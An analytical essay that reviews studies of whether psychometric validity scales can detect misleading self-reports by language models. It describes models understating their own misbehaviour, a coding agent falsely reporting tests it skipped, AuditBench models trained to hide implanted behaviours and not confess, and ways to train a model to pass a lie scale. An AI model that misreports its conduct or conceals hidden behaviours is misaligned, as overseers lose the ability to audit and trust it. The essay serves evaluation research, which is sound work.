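In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions testing abilities such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and bet or decline to bet that it was correct. Cacioli used these choices to calculate six indices modelled on the validity scales of the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory.

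Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps the answer | a = 72 | b = 15 |
| Model withdraws the answer | c = 8 | d = 5 |

Suppose also that it bets on 12 of its 20 wrong answers.

| Index | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Probability that the model keeps an answer, given that it is wrong | 15/20 = .75 |
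| K | Probability that the model bets on an answer, given that it is wrong | 12/20 = .60 |
| Fp | Probability that the model withdraws an answer, given that it is correct | 8/80 = .10 |
| F | Probability that the model withdraws an answer, given that at least 85% of models keep theirs on that question | Requires other models' answers |
| RBS (inverted monitoring) | Fp minus the probability of withdrawing a wrong answer | .10 − .25 = −.15 |
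| TRIN | Share of all decisions that go to the more common option | 87/100 = .87 |

These indices share only their names and general purpose with the clinical scales. The MMPI's L counts claims that are probably false, whereas Cacioli's L uses only answers known to be wrong. A positive RBS means that the model withdraws its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

In April 2026 Cacioli classed a model's confidence as uninterpretable if L was at least .95, if F or Fp was at least .50, or if RBS was above zero. Four of the 20 models met at least one of these conditions: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen 80B, and Gemma 3 1B. Across all 20, L correlated .82 with K, and F correlated .99 with Fp, but L and F were almost unrelated (−.10). Cacioli compared this pattern with the clinical distinction between underreporting and overreporting.

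Cacioli's main test of the indices was the correlation between each model's decisions to keep an answer and whether the answer was correct. The correlation averaged −.20 in the four flagged models and .18 in the other 16, a difference of 2.17 standard deviations. Removing any single model left the difference statistically significant.

### Why the two groups had to differ

Part of this difference follows from the definitions. With the letters from the first table, the inverted-monitoring index and the correlation are:

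RBS = (bc − ad) / ((a + c)(b + d))

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Both denominators are positive, and the numerators are the same number with opposite signs, so a model with a positive RBS must have a negative correlation. In the example, ad is 360 and bc is 120, which gives an RBS of −.15 and a correlation of .18. Three of the four flagged models had a positive RBS, so their correlations had to be negative regardless of how well the screen works. Removing one model at a time cannot correct for this.

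The L threshold does not determine the correlation in the same way, because a model can keep nearly all its wrong answers and its withdrawals can still help identify errors. In Cacioli's later analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 90% of its wrong answers but never withdrew a correct one, and its correlation of .31 was among the highest.

The April screen also passed some signals that contain no information about whether an answer is correct, which is what users of a model's confidence need to know. Cacioli simulated a program that keeps each answer with a probability of 80%, whether or not it is right. Its L is about .80 and its Fp about .20, both well within the limits, and its RBS varies around zero. The screen classified the program as valid, and Cacioli counted this as a success, on the grounds that the screen was meant to detect only extreme response patterns. An MMPI examiner would check for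 random answers before reading L or K.

Cacioli argues that the comparison with clinical tests is structural, not psychological. In both cases an examiner has a set of yes-or-no answers and wants to know whether they depend on the individual items or on a fixed way of responding. A random number generator that kept 95% of its answers would be uninformative for the same reason as a model that did so, even though the generator has no personality and is not managing impressions. This is a good argument for borrowing the sequence of checks, but it gives no reason to read a high L as defensiveness, and Cacioli does not claim that it does.

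### The corrected results

In November 2026 Cacioli published a corrected analysis that replaces the April results. The most serious error concerned DeepSeek-R1, which declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions that required a written answer. The software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and the grading program marked it wrong. R1 therefore appeared to have made 71 confident errors, and its correlation came out at −.80.

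The grading program also made mistakes with real answers, such as rejecting a chemical formula because of how it was typeset. Across all models, about half of the answers marked wrong on the written questions were correct. Cacioli dropped the written questions from the main analysis, which left 452 two-choice items.

| Model flagged in April | Correlation in April | Correlation in November | Verdict in November |
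|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −.80 | .03 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −.00 | .00 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen 80B, reasoning version | .05 | .08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.03 | .10 | Valid |

R1 is still invalid, but for a different reason. It withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so a system that showed users only the answers R1 kept would discard nearly all of its answers. R1 also withdrew all six of its wrong answers, but six is far too few to tell whether it withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones.

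The other two models from the April list that did not pass, by contrast, made too few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and the Qwen model kept 26 of 27. Both rates exceed the threshold for L, but the screen needs at least 35 errors to confirm that a model keeps almost all of them. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 700 questions to make that many.

Cacioli also added the missing check for random answers. A model now counts as valid only if its RBS is clearly below zero. The program that keeps 80% of its answers at random passes this rule in 2–3% of simulations, down from about half under the previous one. Fifteen of the 20 models passed, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano moved to the indeterminate group. Cacioli no longer reports an effect size, because the new rule requires decisions that track correctness and comparing the groups on that correlation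 would be circular.

The correlations between the indices also changed, to .70 for L and K and −.65 for L and F, so the data no longer support two independent dimensions. A model that keeps most answers will usually have a high L and a low F, which is enough to produce a negative correlation between them. The verdicts are also unstable. When Cacioli repeatedly drew half of the questions at random, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

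### Selective prediction and stated confidence

In selective prediction, a system presents the answers a model is most confident about and withholds the rest. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested whether the April screen could predict which models are suitable for this. The outcome measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of .50 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The valid models averaged .62 and the invalid ones .36, a difference of 2.81 standard deviations.

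This was not an independent test, because both measures used the same questions and the same decisions to keep or withdraw answers. When confidence has only two levels, the AUROC is (1 − RBS)/2, or .575 in the invented example. Cacioli combined the two decisions into four levels of confidence, but RBS was still built into the outcome. Screening the models on half the questions and calculating the AUROC on the other half reduced the difference to 1.77, but the recording errors affected both halves.

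Those errors produced the most striking result, an apparent fall in R1's accuracy from 85% to 11% when the system kept only its most confident tenth of answers. In the corrected data, accuracy stays near 98% throughout. Cacioli now describes the comparison as close to circular and reports it only as a description of the models.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small open models 524 trivia questions and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 92% of the stated values were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a value below 50. Cacioli had predicted that at least four models would fail the screen, and all seven did. Results were worse when the models were offered ten verbal categories instead of numbers, with five of them answering fewer than 5% of the questions correctly.

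Small models nearly always state high confidence, and that finding doesn't depend on the screen, but the verdict that they are invalid depends on Cacioli's choice to count any confidence of 50 or more as high. In the November analysis, 33 models answered questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the dividing line at 50, 24 of them were invalid, but with the line between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were valid. The small models' AUROCs ranged from .53 to .68, so even their narrow range of confidence ratings contained some information.

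A model's result in one format is also a poor guide to its result in another. Across the 20 models with both kinds of data, the correlation between keeping answers and correctness was unrelated to the AUROC of stated confidence (rank correlation −.07). R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen reasoning model did not pass with keep-or-withdraw decisions, but had AUROCs of .75 to .77 when they stated their confidence as a number.

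All these indices check a model's reports of confidence, not its trait profile. A model can be polite or rude to users whether or not it recognizes its wrong answers. To apply Cacioli's method to an agreeableness questionnaire, someone would first have to establish which of the model's answers were true.

### Claims to know things that do not exist

Overclaiming tests use a similar method. The examiner mixes real terms with invented ones and asks which are familiar. Suppose two people each claim to know 80% of the real terms, but one also claims 10% of the invented terms and the other claims 60%. The examiner can be sure that the second person is exaggerating, even without knowing how common honest experts are.

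Speed tested GPT-3.5 for false claims using invented words such as "choraline". The model made none, and Speed dropped the test after two sessions. A test cannot track change over time if the model always gets a perfect score, but the result can still be compared with GPT-3.5's impression management score on the BIDR, which was high relative to the average for men. The BIDR scale, which infers exaggeration from claims to unlikely virtues, suggested that GPT-3.5 exaggerates, while the test that could verify exaggeration detected none.

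The two results are compatible, because a model may exaggerate its virtues without exaggerating its vocabulary. It may also easily recognize invented words as invented, since they rarely or never occur in its training text. Han and colleagues included invented entities in half of the factual questions they used to measure honesty, and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. This test is harder than recognizing a made-up word, but it still concerns knowledge, so passing it is weak evidence that a model's claims to be patient or kind are true.

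### Consistent answers without a record of conduct

Some studies show that a model's questionnaire answers are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on seven questionnaires in English and Chinese. The models described themselves as helpful to others and self-controlled, and rejected dominance and cruelty. A classifier could identify the model from its answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

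The instructions allowed models to reply that an item did not apply to them, and 13% of the items still had no usable answer after up to five attempts. The share was 27% for emotional stability but below 3.4% for dominance and sadistic impulses. Models therefore answered most often where the respectable answer was obvious. The researchers suggest that such items are easier for a model to answer than items about feelings or personal history.

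Despite the word "behavioural" in its title, the paper does not compare the models' answers with their conduct outside the questionnaires. The researchers say that such a comparison is still needed. Recognizing a model from its answers cannot replace it, because a model could be recognizable even if it always gave the same false description of itself.

### Prejudice in answers and in tasks

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 17 models. They used three questionnaires and paired each with a task that a user might realistically give a model.

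| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as a high score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for male and female candidates | Different use of gender-stereotyped words for men and women |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who are otherwise identical | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Morality (five values, such as care and authority) | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Advice that favours the value in question |

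Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), and models that valued fairness more tended to have lower hostile sexism scores (−.37). With 17 models, a correlation must reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so these figures are suggestive at best.

Questionnaire scores did not match behaviour on the tasks. For morality, the correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but make more unequal housing recommendations.

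Anyone who relied on the questionnaires would therefore have chosen the wrong models. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people activate a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would also explain why the questionnaires agree with one another, since a model that has learned to reject openly prejudiced statements will reject them on every questionnaire.

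The negative correlations are less certain than the absence of strong positive ones. Jung and colleagues had 16 models left after one could not follow the task instructions, and they used only one task for each questionnaire. Counting stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. Housing recommendations may also reflect a model's assumptions about where people of each race already live. Recommendations based on those assumptions are discriminatory in effect, but they are not evidence of the resentment that the racism questionnaire measures.

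The answers also depended on the order of the response options, which should make no difference. When the researchers reversed the order, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. A model this inconsistent hardly has a stable score to compare with its behaviour.

### Links within a single model

Han and colleagues looked for links between trait scores and behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. The models completed the BFI and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried a penalty. Others measured stereotyped word associations, honesty about uncertainty, and whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

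About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, which is also about what chance would produce. The models' answers were sometimes related to their behaviour, but human research would not help predict how.

The links had the same direction as in humans 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. As with the agreeableness prompt, instructing the models to be self-controlled raised their scores without reliably changing their behaviour, measured here by how many cards they turned over.

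The figures for individual models come from running the tests 27 times on each model, with different system prompts, random seeds and degrees of randomness. If a model had a fixed level of agreeableness, the differences between its runs would mostly be noise, and there is no reason to expect noise in a questionnaire to predict noise in a card game. The questionnaire could therefore rank models correctly even if the link between runs of the same model was weak. Jung and colleagues' comparison between models is a better test of that ranking, and its results were no more encouraging.

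Kocielnik and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, thought the Big Five might be too general. They wrote questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions of this kind correlate about .47 with behaviour. They tested 11 models, putting the questions and the task in the same conversation.

Answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .67 in the honesty task, .47 in the task about giving way to a user and .22 in the card game, while the best Big Five trait for each task reached only .06 or .07. In the test of stereotyped associations, the correlation with stated intentions was −.59, so models gave more stereotyped answers when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire.

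A model that answers the questions and does the tasks in one conversation can read its stated intentions before it acts, so the researchers ran the two in separate conversations. The link between stated intentions and behaviour then disappeared for giving way to users, but remained for honesty and stereotyped associations. Separate conversations are the more realistic test, because people rarely question a model about its intentions just before using it.

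The results also differed by model. Within a single conversation, the average correlation was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An examiner would therefore have to interpret the same stated intention in opposite ways for these two models from one developer, and could learn this only by measuring their behaviour.

### Questions about what chatbots do

Questionnaires written for people may fail because they ask about things that do not apply to chatbots. Contreras avoided this problem with items about chatbot behaviour, but self-reports still hardly matched human ratings, with an average correlation of .09. Unreliable ratings do not explain this result, because the raters were consistent enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the characteristic.

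Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses. People rated this characteristic more consistently than any other, yet self-reports correlated −.14 with their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on self-reported guardedness, but raters placed it slightly above average. Self-reports came closest to the ratings on verbosity, but even there they hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

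Contreras also had three language models rate the same writing samples. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with their requests, self-reports correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with the human raters'. The difference was barely significant with 25 models, and the length and formatting of the replies did not explain it. If the difference is real, a researcher who used only model judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked. The self-reports and the model judges' ratings may both reflect the same picture of a good assistant, which would make their agreement partly a matter of style.

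*AgentHabit* (2026) compared self-reports with what models did while carrying out everyday tasks for a user. It describes behaviour along 23 dimensions, such as what the model does when it cannot satisfy all of a user's requirements. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, choosing the option that best described their typical behaviour. The option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random choices.

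This result is better than those of most of the trait questionnaires, probably because the questions describe specific actions. But random choice is a low standard for self-knowledge. Suppose that 10 of the 14 models usually ask the user which requirement to drop, and that all 14 answer that they do. The self-reports would then be right 71% of the time, although none of them reflected anything specific to the model. A stricter test would check whether a model's own answers predict its behaviour better than another model's answers do.

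*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. It also reports training models from four families to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts. The training improved their predictions of single replies but did not make their descriptions of their general dispositions more accurate. Predicting one reply only requires a model to work out how it would respond to the prompt in front of it, whereas describing a disposition requires it to summarise its behaviour across many prompts it cannot see.

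## Whether a validity scale can tell trained answers from changed behaviour

An examiner who treats a high lie score as a warning about a trait profile relies on an argument with four steps:

1. Most members of the tested group have the faults that the items describe.
2. This respondent therefore probably has most of them too.
3. A respondent who denies them is therefore giving distorted answers.
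4. The same distortion has also improved the respondent's trait scores.

Nearly everyone has gossiped or lost their temper, so at least the first step of the lie-scale argument is reasonable for people. Applying the argument to a language model requires new evidence for every step.

### Whether models have the faults

Lie scales ask about things like gossiping and laughing at a dirty joke. A model has no acquaintances to gossip about and has never laughed, so its denials may be true. But a chatbot that helps a user analyse a colleague's love life is arguably gossiping, and a coding agent that reports a skipped step as finished has covered up a mistake.

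If most of the denials models give are true, an honest model will look like an extreme liar. On a 15-item scale where honest people deny an average of 1.5 faults, an honest model would deny an average of 13.5 if only one model in ten had each fault. Human norms cannot correct for this, because they are based only on how many faults people deny.

Norms for interpreting models' scores would have to be based on data from models. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open models a 48-item questionnaire based on how models answer, and published provisional percentiles for base models and for models with further training. The percentiles exclude 23 models that gave too few usable answers, mostly because they refused, so some of the models most likely to refuse are missing.

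Even complete percentiles would show only whether a model denies more faults than other models do. If every assistant falsely denies giving in to users, a model that does the same gets an average score. To judge the denials, an examiner needs to know how common each fault is in models' actual behaviour.

*Strangers to Themselves* collected this kind of evidence for 12 model versions on nine tests, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. The results also show that other models can be a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Other models' records explained about 90% of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour across situations when the test was whether it cheats to score well on a task, but as little as 3% on tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies.

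### What a false denial means

When a model denies a fault it has, its answer is wrong but may not be self-flattery. In one example from *Strangers to Themselves*, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, although it sometimes did. It made the same prediction about capable AI assistants in general, so the error may have come from a mistaken idea of how assistants behave.

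Across all the models, predictions were also biased in the models' own favour. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest error was on a test of misusing tools under pressure, where they understated their rate by 42 points on average. The researchers also tried a list experiment, which asks only how many statements on a list are true, so that nobody can tell which ones the respondent admits. If the models had known their faults and were hiding them, this might have produced more accurate answers. It did not, but the researchers could not rule out deliberate misreporting.

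The gap between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI agents in general can't show whether training changed only the model's answers or also its behaviour, because a model that really behaves better than most would show the same gap. The gap may still seem a better validity index than a lie score, since it cancels out mistakes about assistants in general.

### Whether the distortion reaches the trait scores

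A model's trait scores may be undistorted even if its denials are distorted. GPT-4's lie score, for example, hardly changed when its trait profile became much less flattering. Plisiecki and colleagues provide a larger test of whether the two kinds of distortion are connected. Half of their items ask about distress, loss of control, personal flaws and questionable ambitions, and denying these resembles scoring high on a lie scale. The other half ask about warmth, happiness and a sense of meaning, and claiming these resembles scoring high on agreeableness.

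In a comparison of 67 base models with versions of the same models that had received further training, warmth scores rose in 62 of the pairs, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for distress and flaws rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. After the researchers adjusted for the tendency to agree with items, the two changes were unrelated (r = −.03). Training therefore made models describe themselves as warmer whether or not it made them deny more flaws, and a validity scale based on denials would miss much of that change.

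This evidence is indirect because only one of the six topics on the distress scale is about admitting flaws. The base models also answered in a different format from the trained ones, which may explain part of the change.

Plisiecki and colleagues describe the denial of distress as socially desirable responding by proxy, in which the people who prepare the training data manage the impression. Their evidence is that models often attribute to a typical person what they deny about themselves. Before further training, one Qwen3.5 model scored 0.47 on the distress scale as itself and about the same when answering as a typical person. Afterwards, it scored 0.08 as itself and 0.45 as a typical person. A model that had really become calmer could give the same answers, and the researchers leave open whether such training changes behaviour or only self-description.

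### Four models with the same lie score

The invented copies A and B both score 46 on agreeableness, but only copy A has stopped insulting rude customers. Suppose the developer also trains a copy C on difficult conversations mixed with the original model's questionnaire answers. Copy C behaves better than the original but answers the questionnaire the same way. The original and all three copies then take a 15-item lie scale.

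| Model | Agreeableness (10 to 50) | Insults in 100 conversations | Lie score (0 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 20 | 12 |
| Copy A: answers and conduct changed | 46 | 2 | 12 |
| Copy B: only answers changed | 46 | 19 | 12 |
| Copy C: only conduct changed | 33 | 2 | 12 |

The original model already denied most of the faults, as many assistants do. None of the training concerned gossip or dirty jokes, so the lie scores did not change. If training had instead taught copies A and B to claim every virtue, both would have scored 15.

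Adding an item about insulting rude customers would not help. Copies A and B would both deny it, A truthfully and B falsely, and both would get the same point. Copy C might still admit to insults it no longer makes. It would then look more candid than copy A, even though its answer was less accurate.

### When training on answers changes conduct

Copy B is an extreme case, because training on questionnaire answers can also change behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models only on ratings of value statements. For each value, such as achievement or security, they trained a version of each model to give the lowest rating to statements expressing that value and its original ratings to all others. They also trained a control version in the same way, with no ratings changed.

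The models then judged real disputes from Reddit, in which people had asked whether they were in the wrong. For each dispute, the researchers noted which verdict to expect from someone who cared less about the value. They then scored how much more weight the trained version gave that verdict than the control did, counting a shift to a neutral verdict as half. A positive score means the judgement moved in the same direction as the ratings.

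| Value the training lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

The same method therefore produced models resembling copy A for some values and copy B for conformity. The wording of the conformity statements seems to be part of the reason. Most were about obeying rules or showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them as descriptions of actions, the scores became positive in all three models but stayed below 4.

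How a model judges a stranger's dispute is only indirect evidence of how it behaves itself. The researchers also tested three models in text adventure games. Lowering the value the models placed on achievement reduced all three game scores, while lowering the value they placed on power had mixed effects.

A developer who wants a flattering profile would usually raise ratings. Judgements moved much less when Nie and colleagues raised ratings than when they lowered them, partly because most ratings were already high. Training towards better answers may therefore be more likely to produce an optimization artifact than these results suggest.

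*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports wider effects. After training on the reactions of an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, its models chose the corresponding belief on a questionnaire more often, even when they answered as a standard assistant. Their behaviour on unrelated tasks also changed. So an examiner who knows that a developer trained a model on self-descriptions still does not know whether its trait scores are artifacts.

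### What a flag would be worth

Suppose that 100 models have favourable profiles, that 60 of these profiles are artifacts, and that a lie scale flags 90% of the artifacts. The scale's value depends on how many of the other 40 models it also flags.

| Share of other models flagged | Artifacts flagged | Other models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is an artifact | Chance that an unflagged model is an artifact |
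|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 54 | 34 | 61% | 50% |
| 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% | 16% |

If the scale flags 85% of the others, a flag hardly changes the probability, which was already 60% before the test.

The figures are invented, but a high rate of false alarms is plausible for a scale whose items describe faults that most assistants deny, truthfully or not. A researcher who tested the scale only on models like copy B would see it flag 90% of them and might think it worked well. The researcher would find the false alarms only by also testing models like copy A.

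### Training a model to pass

If customers rejected models with high lie scores, developers would have a reason to lower the scores. No published study appears to have trained a model to pass a lie scale, so we can only infer from related work what would happen.

The simplest method would be to work backwards from the scoring key, as Cho and colleagues did for trait scores. The developer chooses a believable lie score, such as 4 out of 15, and trains copy B to admit 11 small faults without changing its agreeableness answers. Copy B still scores 46 on agreeableness and now seems as candid as an ordinary person, but it still insults 19 customers in 100.

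Some of copy B's admissions would be false, since it has never laughed at a dirty joke. An honest model that denied laughing at one would get a worse lie score than a model trained to say falsely that it had. Anyone who used the scale to choose between the two would favour the model that makes false statements.

A model may not need training on the particular items, because Han and colleagues found that models already know the items and scoring rules of common questionnaires. New items would not fully solve this, because models can also recognize which answers look good. When Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable various traits are, the ratings closely matched published averages from large groups of people. A model that had learned not to look too perfect could use the same knowledge to choose some modest answers.

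Developers could also lower the reported score without any training, by choosing which runs to publish. If a model passes the lie scale in 20% of runs, a developer who runs it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one pass.

Training can also make a model conceal serious misconduct. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with implanted hidden behaviours, built for testing detection methods. Its developers trained the models not to confess when asked directly, because confession would make them too easy to catch. The same model could in principle learn to admit trivial faults while hiding the implanted behaviour.

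Training a model to make accurate admissions is also difficult because the training can change the behaviour being admitted to. This happened in *Strangers to Themselves* when models were trained on records of their own behaviour, so after training they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. Suppose a model learns from its record that it gives in to 30% of users, but the training raises the rate to 45%. Its admission of 30% is then out of date, and only a new measurement would reveal this.

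### Items based on recorded faults

A lie scale for models would be most likely to work on faults that an examiner can check in the model's own logs. Suppose that in 1,000 coding sessions an agent claimed 120 times to have run tests that it had not run. If the agent then denies ever reporting checks it did not carry out, the examiner can tell from the logs that the denial is false, without needing norms or guessing whether the fault applies.

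Writing good items would still be difficult. Contreras avoided words such as "always" and "never" in questionnaire items for models because these words produce uniform answers. Items that ask a model to criticize itself have the same problem, since models uniformly disagree that they do anything "unnecessarily". Traditional lie items often rely on both kinds of wording. A softer item, such as one about declining requests that others might accept, gets more varied answers, but a denial is harder to prove false. Asking for a number may be better, since the examiner can compare an estimate such as "none in 1,000 sessions" with the logs.

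The examiner would also need to try more than one format. Contreras measured the same characteristics with rating items and with scenarios that asked the model to choose a response, and the two sets of model rankings were almost uncorrelated (an average correlation of −.07). A lie scale might therefore flag different models depending on its format. About half of the items should describe a fault and the other half the absence of one, because five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same rating to all 300 items of a personality questionnaire.

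An examiner who has logs of rude replies can tell from them that a model is rude, so lie-scale items about recorded faults are useful only if false denials in one area predict inflated answers in another. For instance, models that falsely deny skipping tests might also exaggerate their patience with customers, for which no logs exist. The last step of the original argument assumes the same link, and Plisiecki and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because warmth and denial moved separately.

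Using unseen items is another possible improvement. New statements about agreeableness might expose copy B if it had only memorized ideal answers to 50 particular statements, but they could not expose a model that had learned to describe itself as agreeable in any words. Training on some items can change a model's answers to others. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, ratings of statements that the models had never seen fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale.

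### Comparing versions of the same model

Examiners can also give a model the same questions before and after training. Each model then serves as its own comparison, so norms aren't needed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this effect.

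The models' self-descriptions broadly matched their behaviour. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between how harmful a model was and how harmful it rated itself was .79. The match was poorer after the repair. On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness had risen from 0.07 to 0.71 and fell only to 0.43 after the repair, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not equivalent, and the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each question. Still, the self-ratings alone would have made the repair look more complete than it was, particularly in the two smaller model sizes.

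### A validation study with sibling models

The direct way to test a lie scale is to train sibling models, which share a starting model but are trained in different, known ways, and see whether the scale distinguishes them. No published study appears to have given a lie scale to siblings that have matching trait scores but behave differently, so the design that follows is a proposal.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the closest existing experiment, in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained six versions of one Qwen model on different kinds of harmful data, then asked each whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The table also shows how often at least one of ten replies to a question was harmful.

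| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models behaved harmfully but identified with the aligned system every time. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own harmful replies beside an alternative, it picked its own as more typical only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless replies. But when Weckauff and colleagues asked the three models to rate themselves for misalignment, the ratings were 0.28 to 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. Their self-descriptions had changed in the ratings but not in which system they identified with. These models would be good test cases for a lie scale, though nobody appears to have given them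 one.

A full study would need versions of all four invented models, built from several starting models by different developers. It should also include control models that receive the same questionnaire training but with their original answers, like the control used by Nie and colleagues. Without these controls, a scale that only detected recent training could appear to detect artifacts.

The researchers should measure conduct before they use the lie scale, because training does not always have the intended effect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 of the *AuditBench* models showed their documented behaviours. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. A researcher who had relied on the documentation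 would have mislabelled the other six. The researchers should therefore decide whether a sibling counts as an artifact from its measured conduct, not from how it was trained.

The main comparison would be between siblings like copy A and siblings like copy B with nearly equal trait scores, because if the trait scores differed, the lie scale might seem to work merely by tracking them. The researchers should choose the items and the cutoff using some families of models and test them on others. Testing more siblings would also make the results more precise. If the scale flagged 4 of 20 siblings like copy A, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. With 20 of 100, the range would narrow to about 13% to 29%, though it would be wider if siblings from the same family tend to give similar answers.

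The result would favour the scale if it flagged most siblings like copy B and few like copy A in families not used to design it. The scale should also predict conduct better than either the trait score alone or the model's answers about AI agents in general. A scale that flagged 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would be useful even if nobody knew why it worked.

If the scale flagged both groups about equally often, that would count strongly against it, however high the lie scores were. The same would be true if it flagged the control siblings as often as the artifacts, or if it worked in one model family but gave reversed results in another. With reversed results, an examiner would not know which way to read a new model's score.

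If the scale passed these tests, the researchers should train some of the siblings like copy B to admit small faults and test them again on new items. If the scale then stopped detecting them, it might still be useful for research on models whose developers had no reason to train against it, but it would not be safe for approving models whose developers knew they had to pass it.
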